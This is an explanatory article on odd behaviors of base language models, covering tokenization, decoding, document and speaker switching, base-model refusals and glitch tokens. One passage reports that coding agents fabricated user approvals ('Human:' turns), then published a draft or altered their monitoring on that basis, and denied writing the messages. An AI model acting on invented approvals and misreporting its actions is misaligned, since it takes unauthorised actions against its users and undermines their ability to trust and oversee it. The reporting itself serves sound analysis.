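# Anomalous behaviors of base language models with no human counterpart

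## What a base model learns and what counts as non-human output

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers usually turn it into a chat assistant through further training, called post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay that interprets assistants as characters simulated by the underlying network, uses the term "base model" only for the network before post-training.

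People wrote most of the documents, so one would expect a base model's output to look like something a person wrote. Usually it does. But base models also do things that hardly any author does:

- In document switching, a text turns without notice into a different document, or a different speaker takes over.
- A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes the output erratic when it appears in the input.
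- A repetition loop is output that repeats a word or passage and does not get out of it.
- Regurgitation is the exact or nearly exact reproduction of a passage from the training documents.
- Prompt sensitivity means that a change with no effect on a prompt's meaning, such as an extra space, changes the output a lot.

Anomalous output can come from the network, the training documents, or the program that picks words from the network's probabilities. The documents can contain text that no person composed, and the program can produce odd text even when the probabilities are right. Separating these causes requires some vocabulary and a little probability theory.

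### Tokens and embeddings

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, most often by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring pair. In a toy corpus that contains *the* three times, *then* twice and *hen* once, the pair h-e occurs six times, t-h five times and e-n three times, so the first merge creates the entry *he*. The most frequent pair is then t-he, with five occurrences, so the second merge creates *the*. The third joins *the* and *n*, which makes *then* a single token. *Hen* is still two tokens, *he* and *n*. A fourth merge would join those too, after which *he* would remain in the vocabulary but no longer occur as a token in the corpus.

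Real tokenizers run tens of thousands of such merges. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists vocabularies from 32,000 entries (Llama 2) to 256,000 (Gemma). It also notes that developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, typically on a smaller dataset, so some entries hardly ever appear in the model's training data. These under-trained tokens are the main cause of glitch tokens. Spaces and capitals also affect how text is split. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, *anyhow* in mid-sentence is one token and *Anyhow* at the start of a sentence is two, so the network gets a different input where a reader barely notices a difference.

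Inside the network each token has an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that training adjusts. The network condenses the context so far into a single list of numbers and compares it with a vector for every vocabulary entry. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the comparison as an inner product, which yields one score $z_v$ per token $v$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

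$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words for simplicity, the probabilities for the next one are 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*. If *all* comes next, the probability of *the* after it is 0.77. The continuation *all the* therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

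$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A base model's next-token probabilities exactly determine a probability for every possible text. "The learned distribution" refers to the resulting distribution over texts.

Products of many probabilities become tiny, so a token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, is easier to work with. *All* has a surprise of 0.82 nats and *the* after it has 0.26 (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The average, 0.54 nats per token, is the model's log loss on this two-word text. Entropy is the average surprise of the tokens the model itself generates. For the four-word distribution above, it is 0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53, about 1.21 nats.

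KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model assigns heads a probability of 70%. The model's average log loss on real flips is 0.696 nats per flip. The coin's entropy accounts for 0.673 of this, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. The remaining 0.023 is the KL divergence from the coin to the model, the loss added by the model's error. The model's own entropy is 0.611, so flips sampled from it are more predictable than real ones.

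*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss on human text. Too much entropy goes with incoherent output, and too little with repetitive output. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a model to match the distribution of human text. For example, a model that wrongly gives a biased coin a 50% chance of heads is still calibrated, because its entropy and log loss are both 0.693 nats.

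Training lowers the log loss on the corpus, and Aboulalaâ shows that this is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the corpus to the model. Divergence in this direction rises a lot when a model gives very little probability to text that does occur, but only a little when it spreads a few percent over text that never occurs.

### Decoding

Decoding turns the model's distribution into text by picking a token, appending it to the context and running the network again.

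Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here *all*. Plain sampling, or ancestral sampling, draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks *all* 44% of the time and *that* 8% of the time. Temperature sampling divides every score by a number $T$ before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models*, setting $T=0.5$ raises the probability of *all* from 44% to 59%, and $T=0.1$ raises it to 95%, which is close to greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution instead.

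Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$, *all*, *the* and *your* together reach 0.92, so *that* drops out and the other three scale up to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Both methods cut off the vocabulary's long tail of implausible tokens. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of drawing at least one is 78% within 50 tokens and practically 100% within 500. A bad token stays in the context and affects everything after it.

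These fixes make the text more readable but less useful as evidence about the model. Plain sampling follows the multiplication rule above step by step, so it produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends it for studying the model. All the other methods sample from an altered distribution. Top-p in particular makes some human choices impossible, so the output can't match a person who would have written *that*. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this effect with the exclusion rate, which is how often the token in a real human text lies outside the set that a decoder keeps. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) equates temperature 1 with plain sampling, but a published temperature of 1 means plain sampling only if no top-p or top-k cut also applies. Log loss avoids the problem because it is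 measured on human text without a decoder.

### Why the likeliest text is not a typical one

Greedy decoding can produce output that is unrepresentative of the model. The standard example is a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it will almost certainly never occur. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so exactly 60 heads comes up 8% of the time, and between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time.

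*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states that typical sequences are those whose total surprise is close to the average, and that for long sequences they hold nearly all the probability. For a 60%-heads coin, all heads falls outside that set because it is too predictable. Its probability per flip is 0.6, while the typical value is about 0.51 according to *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022). The effect also appears in short sequences. For 20 flips of a 70%-heads coin, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) calculates that 13, 14 or 15 heads account for over 53% of the probability, while all heads accounts for less than 0.1%.

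If a model has perfectly learned the distribution of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the KL divergence between coin and model is zero, but greedy decoding will output heads every time. No real coin behaves like that. A loop under greedy decoding is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned the wrong distribution.

The coin example does not carry over exactly to text, because the theorem about typical sequences assumes a regularity that documents with endings lack. More direct evidence also suggests that decoding cannot explain everything. If the learned distribution equaled the human one, plain samples would read like human text, but *Locally Typical Sampling* reports that people often found such samples incoherent, at least for models from 2022 and earlier.

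### Four steps and one test

Loose use of the phrase "what the model writes" conflates four things: the human text distribution, which is how frequently people write different texts; the training corpus that developers assemble; the learned distribution that training produces; and the text that a decoder emits, usually after altering the learned probabilities. Aboulalaâ gives each of these its own symbol, but treats the corpus as a fair sample of everything written in the language and concedes that this is an idealization.

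Web pages include logs, templates and duplicates that nobody composed as prose, and a growing share comes from earlier language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. Developers then filter and reweight the text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes raising the share of science and software pages well above their natural level. In one example from the report, developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic's text and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also often put short, unrelated documents in the same training block, with only a delimiter between them.

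The learned distribution is supposed to differ from the corpus. A model that matched the corpus exactly would give every new text zero probability and could only reproduce text from the corpus. Regurgitation is in this sense fitting the corpus too closely, and it needs a different explanation from a garbled reply to a rare token.

The test for any strange output is whether a human author would plausibly write it in that context and, if not, which of the four steps introduced the difference. If a model is given the opening of a travel article and continues with the same sentence two hundred times, it has done something no travel writer does. If the run used greedy decoding, the first check is to repeat it with plain sampling. If the loops vanish, the decoder caused them. If they persist, the corpus may be the cause, since scraped pages do contain mechanical repetition, and a model that loops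 as often as those pages do in the same context is an accurate model of a bad sample. The learned distribution is at fault only where loops are more common than they are in the corpus in that context.

A single sample is rarely enough to show that a person could not plausibly have written it, because people recite poems from memory, paste in error logs and type the same insult forty times. Comparing how often the model produces such text with how often people do in the same context can settle the question. With glitch tokens and prompt sensitivity, each output may look ordinary. The useful comparison is then between how the model and a person respond to a change in the input, for instance whether an extra space would lead a person to give a different answer.

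### Base and post-trained models

Some outputs that look like failures are text a person could have written. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work on GPT in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer, but a base model's task is to continue the text, and a person writing a page of classroom exercises might have written the same next line.

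Each stage of post-training deliberately moves the model away from the distribution it learned from documents. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages: imitation of good responses to instructions, training toward the responses that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss on human text, much as cutting off the low-probability tail does, and that the largest tuned models have too little entropy. Post-training can therefore hide a base model's odd behaviors or introduce new ones.

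Many published tests nevertheless use post-trained models, or mix them with base models. Land and Bartolo, for example, list a chat version of Qwen1.5 in the same table as GPT-2. A finding about a chat model is at best indirect evidence about base models, and any result is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which kind they tested.

Even the label "base" has become unreliable. *Olmo 3* describes a second stage of base-model training, called midtraining, that uses 100 billion tokens. Instruction data makes up about 6% of the mix and written-out reasoning about 8%, and more than half of the mix is labeled "synth", for synthetic. Arcee AI has responded by releasing two base versions of one model. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a snapshot after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, and the ordinary base version continues to 17 trillion. The announcement, *Trinity Large*, calls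 the snapshot "what many would consider a true base model". Comparing the two could show which anomalies the later data adds or removes, but some differences could instead come from the ordinary version's seven trillion extra tokens of training.

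## Observation of raw samples: switching between documents and speakers

The simplest way to look at a learned distribution is to give a model almost nothing to continue and read what comes out.

### Samples from an almost empty prompt

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, sampled text from sixteen open models: two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, two from DeepSeek, five from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. They wrote 36 short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," or "This article presents". Some were only punctuation marks. For each sample, they gave the model one opening at random, without a chat template, the markup that normally identifies the speaker to a chat model. The model then wrote until it produced an end-of-text token or reached 4,096 tokens. They collected 16,000 samples per model, 256,000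 in total, all at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

Most of the texts read like ordinary documents, but each model family favored different subjects. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) made up over half of what GPT-OSS wrote, much of it college-level algorithm problems. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and its programming texts leaned toward Fortran. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. When Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves, both halves gave nearly the same mix of subjects. But openings with phrases typical of research papers produced more text about medicine and biology.

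Some samples got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou called a text degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the output. By that definition, 6.8% of all samples were degenerate, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and over 96% of the repetitions continued to the token limit. In GPT-OSS they began on average after 6,922 characters, so shorter samples would not have shown many of them. The repeated phrases were often chat closings. Expressions like "let me know" and "thank" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. One GPT-OSS loop alternated between "You're welcome!" and "Thank you!"

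All sixteen models had gone through post-training, so these numbers are only limited evidence about base models. Leaving out the chat template changes the output a lot. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly produced rivers and weavers with the template, and mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows without it. But leaving out the template does not undo post-training. GPT-OSS's tendency to produce algorithm problems could come from its pretraining corpus or from later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the samples don't show which. The top-p cutoff may also change how often loops start.

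Base models can generate text from just the token that marks the beginning of a document. With greedy decoding, the base version of Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic exercise with its answer. Mistral's base model started a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Olmo 1.7 wrote a programming question in the style of a help forum. Google's Gemma produced only more start tokens, possibly because the copy of the model was faulty. Arithmetic drills in this format are rare on ordinary web pages, so the Llama sample suggests that Meta added exercise collections to the corpus. It doesn't show that drills are common there, because choosing the most likely token at each step can produce very untypical text.

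It would be a mistake to expect random output from an empty prompt. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far a model's next-token distribution is from uniform, as a KL divergence scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a distribution with entropy $H$, this comes to

$$1-\frac{H}{\log V}$$

Across seven models, the distribution stayed concentrated even when the input was empty or consisted of nonsense syllables. This is less strange than it sounds, because a distribution can score as highly concentrated and still leave real doubt about the next word. The four-word distribution after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 nats, which would give it a concentration score of 0.89 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Human documents also don't begin with uniformly random tokens, so an accurate model's output shouldn't either.

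### How training joins documents

Kwon and Zou ended each sample at the first end-of-text token, so their collection can't contain the most easily explained kind of document switch, which arises from the way developers feed documents into training.

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, for example 2,048 tokens, and most documents are shorter than that. Padding each one with blanks would waste computation, so developers string documents together, usually with a separator token after each, and cut the stream at regular intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this packing with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8. Leaving separators aside, the first sequence holds the first eight tokens of the first document, and the second holds that document's remaining six tokens and the first two of the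 next. Continuing this way splits three of the five documents across sequences.

A network trained on documents joined by separators learns that an unrelated text follows each separator. If the software lets generation run past a separator and hides it, the reader sees one text turn into another, such as a recipe into a court ruling. The network has correctly reproduced the pattern of its training data. If documents average 800 tokens, an accurate model that writes 4,096 tokens without stopping should cross about five boundaries.

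In the usual setup, the prediction of each token can also draw on everything earlier in the sequence, including the unrelated document before the separator. Developers can block this with an attention mask. The probability of a packed sequence $C$ is then a product over separate documents, where $d_{ij}$ is token $j$ of document $i$:

$$P(C)=\prod_{i}\prod_{j}P(d_{ij}\mid d_{i1},\dots,d_{i(j-1)})$$

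In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested what difference this makes. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, varying only the packing and the mask. They then measured perplexity ($e$ raised to the log loss in nats) on new documents, given to the models one at a time.

| Training setup | All text, 2,048-token sequences | All text, 8,192-token sequences | Code only, 8,192-token sequences |
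|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents, no mask | 9.17 | 9.07 | 7.50 |
| Documents from the same source, no mask | 8.83 | 8.85 | 7.01 |
| Documents with similar wording, no mask | 8.55 | 8.29 | 5.46 |
| Mask between documents | 8.41 | 8.08 | 5.01 |

Unrelated neighboring documents make a model worse at predicting text, especially code. The drop in perplexity from 7.50 to 5.01 equals 0.40 nats per token. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to distraction by irrelevant context. In a smaller comparison, *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean language model, gives an average test score of 44.48% with the mask and 43.38% without it.

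Attention across document boundaries can also help if the neighboring documents are related. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued training instruction-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, packing together articles listed under the same quiz question. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on questions that require facts from several articles rose from 58.6% with one article per sequence to 64.6% with four, but fell to 57.7% with ten. The gains depended on allowing attention between articles. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports a consistent result. Masking attention between documents worked best for ordinary data, but its effect was within the noise for simple rephrasings of existing documents.

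Some developers now do more than mask attention between documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mask that limits each token's attention to its own document, a position count that restarts at every boundary, and a training loss that omits the first token of each new document. A network trained this way gets no training signal about how one document should follow another. If a program makes it write past a separator with the old document still in its context, training has not covered that situation, and the "correct reproduction" explanation no longer applies.

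Cutting documents into pieces does a different kind of harm by training the model to give the beginning of a text too little weight. Ding and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy process in which the first symbol is a fair coin flip and each later symbol copies the first with probability $p$. One model trains on whole sequences, and a second trains on sequences missing their first symbol, so it learns to predict from the first symbol it sees as if that were a noisy copy. With $p=0.9$, the first model correctly assigns a 90% probability to the second symbol matching the first, while the second model assigns only $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. The second model's loss on that symbol is 0.350 nats, compared with a possible 0.325, and unlimited training data would not close the gap.

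Something similar seems to happen with real text. Ding and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with a packing method that cuts only documents longer than a full sequence. Scores on tests of following the given context rose by a relative 16.8%, and statements that the context contradicted or didn't support fell by up to 58.3%. Straying from the context is a plausible first step toward switching documents, though it isn't a switch in itself.

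### Which switches the corpus explains

These experiments measured loss, perplexity and test scores, which are only indirect evidence about switching in generated text. A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could take two models like Zhao and colleagues', identical except for the mask, sample from each both past the separator and without it, and count how often the text changes document.

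Packing also doesn't explain why a model switches documents in the middle of a paragraph, such as from a travel article to a software manual, unless the developers left out the separators between documents. When separators are included, they mark every change of document inside a training sequence, and a document that gets cut off is the last one in its sequence. The model is therefore never trained on a sequence in which one document breaks off and another begins without a separator.

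Web pages are a better candidate. A scraped news page may contain the article, headlines of unrelated stories, a subscription form and a few reader comments, and text extraction often runs them together. Kwon and Zou found loops made of this kind of boilerplate. In one Llama sample, lines inviting the reader to follow an account on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram keep repeating. If a model jumps between subjects no more often than the pages do, it matches the corpus. But if 3% of travel pages contain an unmarked jump to another subject and 10% of the model's travel pages do, the corpus accounts for less than a third of the model's pages with jumps.

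Jumps in mid-sentence are harder to explain by page layout. Some probably begin when the model happens to sample a token that mostly occurs in another kind of text. Anyone who saves the token probabilities can check this, since the switch should begin at a token with a very low probability. A gradual drift would look different, and long samples do tend to become less predictable as they go on. The labels in Kwon and Zou's public collection don't show either pattern, because the labeling model gave each text only one subject, even if the text changed subject halfway.

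### Two speakers, one model

A base model that continues a dialogue writes both sides of it. Humans do this too when they write plays or post transcripts. It becomes a problem when one of the speakers is supposed to be a live person, because the model writes that person's lines as well.

Chat models don't normally write the user's turn, because post-training teaches them to end their reply with an end-of-turn token, and the surrounding software stops there and waits for the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) removed the software stop. They gave eleven post-trained open models a question and an answer, added the markup that opens the user's turn, and let each model write what the user would say next. Another model judged whether this message was a real reaction to the answer.

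With greedy decoding, the models hardly ever wrote a real follow-up when generating the user's next turn. After grade-school math problems, five of eight Qwen3.5 models never did. They typically repeated the original question word for word or carried on as the assistant. Few people respond to a correct answer by pasting in the whole question again. At temperature 1.0, however, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real follow-ups rose from 0% to 22% on the math problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of expert science questions, so its repetition is partly an effect of always taking the most likely token. This does not explain GPT-OSS-120B's failures on the math problems, where sampling raised the rate only to 0.1%. The study included no base models, so it does not show whether post-training damaged an ability to write the user's part or the ability was never there.

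In 2026, users of coding agents began to report invented user turns. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young described cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, it would write a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it, sometimes changing how it monitored the run. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter described a case in which the agent asked whether to commit some code, and a "Yes, please commit" appeared that the user had never typed. When the user objected, the agent denied that the message was its own.

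Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* describes a case that had more of an effect. Dwyer asked for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude found them, wrote itself a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should deploy, and then published the draft. When asked about this, Claude insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

It isn't clear whether the model or the software around it causes the error. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) suspected the software, which might be filing the model's own notes as user messages. He later added that people had seen similar behavior in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's, often when a conversation was close to the maximum length. A user report on the forum of Cursor, a different coding tool, also suggests that the fault isn't confined to Claude Code. In *Agent appears to inject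 fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), an agent running Opus 4.7 produced a "Human:" message with a date, a time and the user's supposed choice of option B, and then responded to it. The raw tokens would show whether the model generated the words or the software attached the wrong label. In a later version of Claude Code, notifications about background tasks state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent won't act on a made-up approval.

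All of these cases involve post-trained models, and a rate can't be estimated from a handful of user reports. The cases are consistent with a model trained on transcripts sometimes continuing the transcript past its own turn. Writing the other person's next turn is a faithful way to continue a transcript, but it is an error in a live conversation because that person has not spoken.

### Base models that sound like chatbots

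Many recent base models also switch speakers in the other direction, into the voice of an assistant. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, with labels marking the user's and assistant's turns. They generated replies with greedy decoding and counted those that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so they were not refusing indiscriminately.

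One explanation is that the corpus now contains a lot of chatbot output. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of AI text on the web makes that plausible, though most such text is presumably not chat dialogue. Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Commenters on the refusal study pointed out that Qwen2's training data includes instruction data and text synthesized by earlier Qwen models. They also noted that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's corpus. Such filtering could contribute to refusals by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests.

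One of Kwon and Zou's samples, from DeepSeek, looks like a page from such a dataset. It is a structured record containing a math question from "human" and a solution from "gpt", in a format that people use for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Kwon and Zou leave open whether DeepSeek had memorized a real record or generated a new one in the same format. Either way, the change of speaker is part of the file, so a model that left it out would model the file less accurately.

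Leaked chatbot text does not easily explain refusals in LLaMA 1, the oldest of the three base models. Meta trained it on web text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often resembled a chat model's. Kissane and colleagues also computed a single direction in each model's internal activations from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, but not in LLaMA 1. Leaked chatbot text may therefore explain the polished style of newer base models better than it explains refusal itself. However, LLaMA 1 was also weaker than the other two, and three models are too few to separate the effect of leaked text from that of capability.

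Human writing offers some precedent for this, since people in the role of an assistant do turn down improper requests. One commenter noted that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman", so the label in the prompt may account for much of the refusal behavior. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public corpus called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used the plain labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when an introduction described a chat between a curious user and a polite artificial intelligence assistant, often with a reply that it did not understand. Another participant searched the Pile for text like one of Pythia's refusals and found none. If that result holds up, the network assembled the refusal from what people had written about assistants and machines rather than copying it from the corpus.

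## Case reports and vocabulary scans: glitch tokens

With a glitch token, the odd behavior depends on a single vocabulary entry. Researchers can put the entry into a prompt, swap it for another and compare the results. If the model's weights are public, they can also inspect the entry's embedding. This makes the behavior easier to explain than a model changing subject halfway through a text.

### The " SolidGoldMagikarp" case

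In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-2 and the open model GPT-J, which share a vocabulary, into clusters of related words. To see what a cluster had in common, they looked up the token closest to its center. The same few strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " externalToEVA". Each is a single token that begins with a space. Many of these tokens lay unusually close to the average of all embeddings. In GPT-J, most tokens are about 1 away from that average, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 away.

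Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, asked ChatGPT about the string and got a baffling answer. They then tested davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They asked it to repeat each string, using twelve wordings of the request at temperature 0, and it could not repeat many of them. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you". Others gave a different word, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", or spelled out something unrelated letter by letter. A few were insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot".

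Running the same prompt again sometimes gave a different reply, even though temperature 0 should always select the most likely token. This can happen when two tokens are almost equally likely, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which one is selected.

The strings came from places where people or programs repeat the same text many times. Six are user names from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward together, one number per post. A leaderboard there lists the most active counters. Ten strings come from files of the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and several others come from the page code of an online shop. A group of Japanese strings belongs to the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three of those are pieces of the Japanese rendering of "thirty-one", from a promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

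### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The best-known outputs all come from models tuned to follow instructions. A base model that doesn't repeat a string on request may just be continuing the text in some other plausible way. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) therefore gave base models a pattern to continue: three strings, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and then a fourth string followed by only an arrow. The table shows how many strings each model copied correctly.

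| Base model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are the important control because random letters and digits are at least as unfamiliar as a Reddit user name. GPT-J copied all of them, probably because the tokenizer splits random strings into short, common tokens but keeps the user name as one rare token. A person copying letters would have no such reason to find the user name harder.

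The base models' replies to direct requests were blander than those of davinci-instruct-beta and contained many apologies. GPT-2 XL sometimes produced loops about being the most powerful one in the world. Rumbelow and Watkins did not compare these results with results for ordinary strings in the same prompts, so the loops may have little to do with the glitch tokens.

Token probabilities show this behavior more clearly than samples do. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* compares several of OpenAI's base models with tuned models that descend from them. One prompt asks the model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and starts the answer with "The word is". The base model code-davinci-002 gives a probability of 32.0% to a token that begins "disperse" and 32.7% to one that begins "distribute". Four other base models give each of these tokens less than 0.1%. Of the two models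 that OpenAI trained from code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 gives 99.99% to the "disperse" token and text-davinci-003 gives 99.84% to the "distribute" token.

In this case, the base model already had the odd association, divided between two words, and post-training made one of them nearly certain in each tuned descendant. This helps explain why tuned models look stranger on these tokens, since they give the same odd answer every time while a base model's samples vary.

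The match was weaker for the smaller models. Ada, the smallest base model, gave its tuned descendant's favorite token a probability of 0.30%, hardly more than the 0.20% given by the unrelated davinci. Two tuned models matched none of the base models. The post's explanation is that an untrained embedding stays near its random starting values, so chance determines which words it resembles, and models with the same starting values should share oddities. Comparing a base model with its descendants can't confirm this, because the descendants inherit all of its weights. Testing it would require comparing base models trained on different data from the same starting values.

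### How a token stays under-trained

A string can have its own token and still hardly occur in the training data for several reasons. The simplest is that the tokenizer's data differs from the training corpus. For instance, if only the tokenizer's data includes a counting forum's leaderboard, the user names become tokens that the model is never trained on.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments behind, like *he* in the toy corpus, which dropped out of use once *hen* became a token. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is entry 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42,090. Entries are in merge order, so the longer token was added immediately after the shorter one, and it replaced the shorter one in nearly all of its occurrences. Similarly, in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, the fragment " practition" occurs only 13 times outside "practitioner" and "practitioners",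 mostly in misspellings.

Land and Bartolo also found processing errors. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a Chinese and English base model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled the code for a new line and left its "n" attached to the next word. StarCoder2's developers published the tokenizer's data for this family of coding models, so Land and Bartolo could trace entries to their sources. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats Latin filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Some Swiss German tokens came from one list of solutions to a word game. Byte-pair encoding counts every occurrence of a string, even within the same document, so one repetitive file is enough to create an entry.

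The effect on the network is different for reading a token and for writing it. Most current models store two vectors per token, one for each purpose. The input vector affects the calculation only when the token appears in the text. If it never appears, the only thing that can change the vector is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the vector after $n$ steps is

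$$e_v^{(n)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\, e_v^{(0)}$$

For example, with $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the vector has 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps and still points in its random initial direction. Without weight decay, the vector doesn't change.

The output vector $w_v$, in contrast, changes at every step, because the softmax gives every token some probability. If $h$ is the network's summary of the context, plain gradient descent changes the vector as follows:

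$$w_v \leftarrow w_v - \eta\,\big(P(v\mid \text{context}) - y_v\big)\,h$$

Here $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an absent token it is always 0, so each step pushes the token's vector away from $h$ and lowers the token's probability. The vectors of absent tokens all receive similar pushes, so they end up pointing in similar directions.

A model therefore learns very well not to write tokens that never appear in its training data, but it learns nothing about how to read them. When it is asked to repeat such a token, the input gives it no usable information, and the correct output is a token that training has made improbable in every context.

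GPT-2 uses the same vector to read a token and to write it, so a glitch token's input vector is whatever best keeps that token out of the output. This doesn't fully explain where glitch tokens lie, however. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both share vectors in this way, but glitch tokens are close to the average embedding in GPT-2 small and unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values may explain the difference.

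### Scanning a whole vocabulary

Because glitch tokens aren't always close to the average, a search needs a more dependable sign. Land and Bartolo derived one from the mechanism just described. For models with separate input vectors, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector, because decay makes unused ones short. For models with shared vectors, they first average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved entries, to get a reference vector $u$. They then compute each token's cosine distance from it:

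$$C_v = 1 - \frac{w_v \cdot u}{\|w_v\|\,\|u\|}$$

A small distance means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

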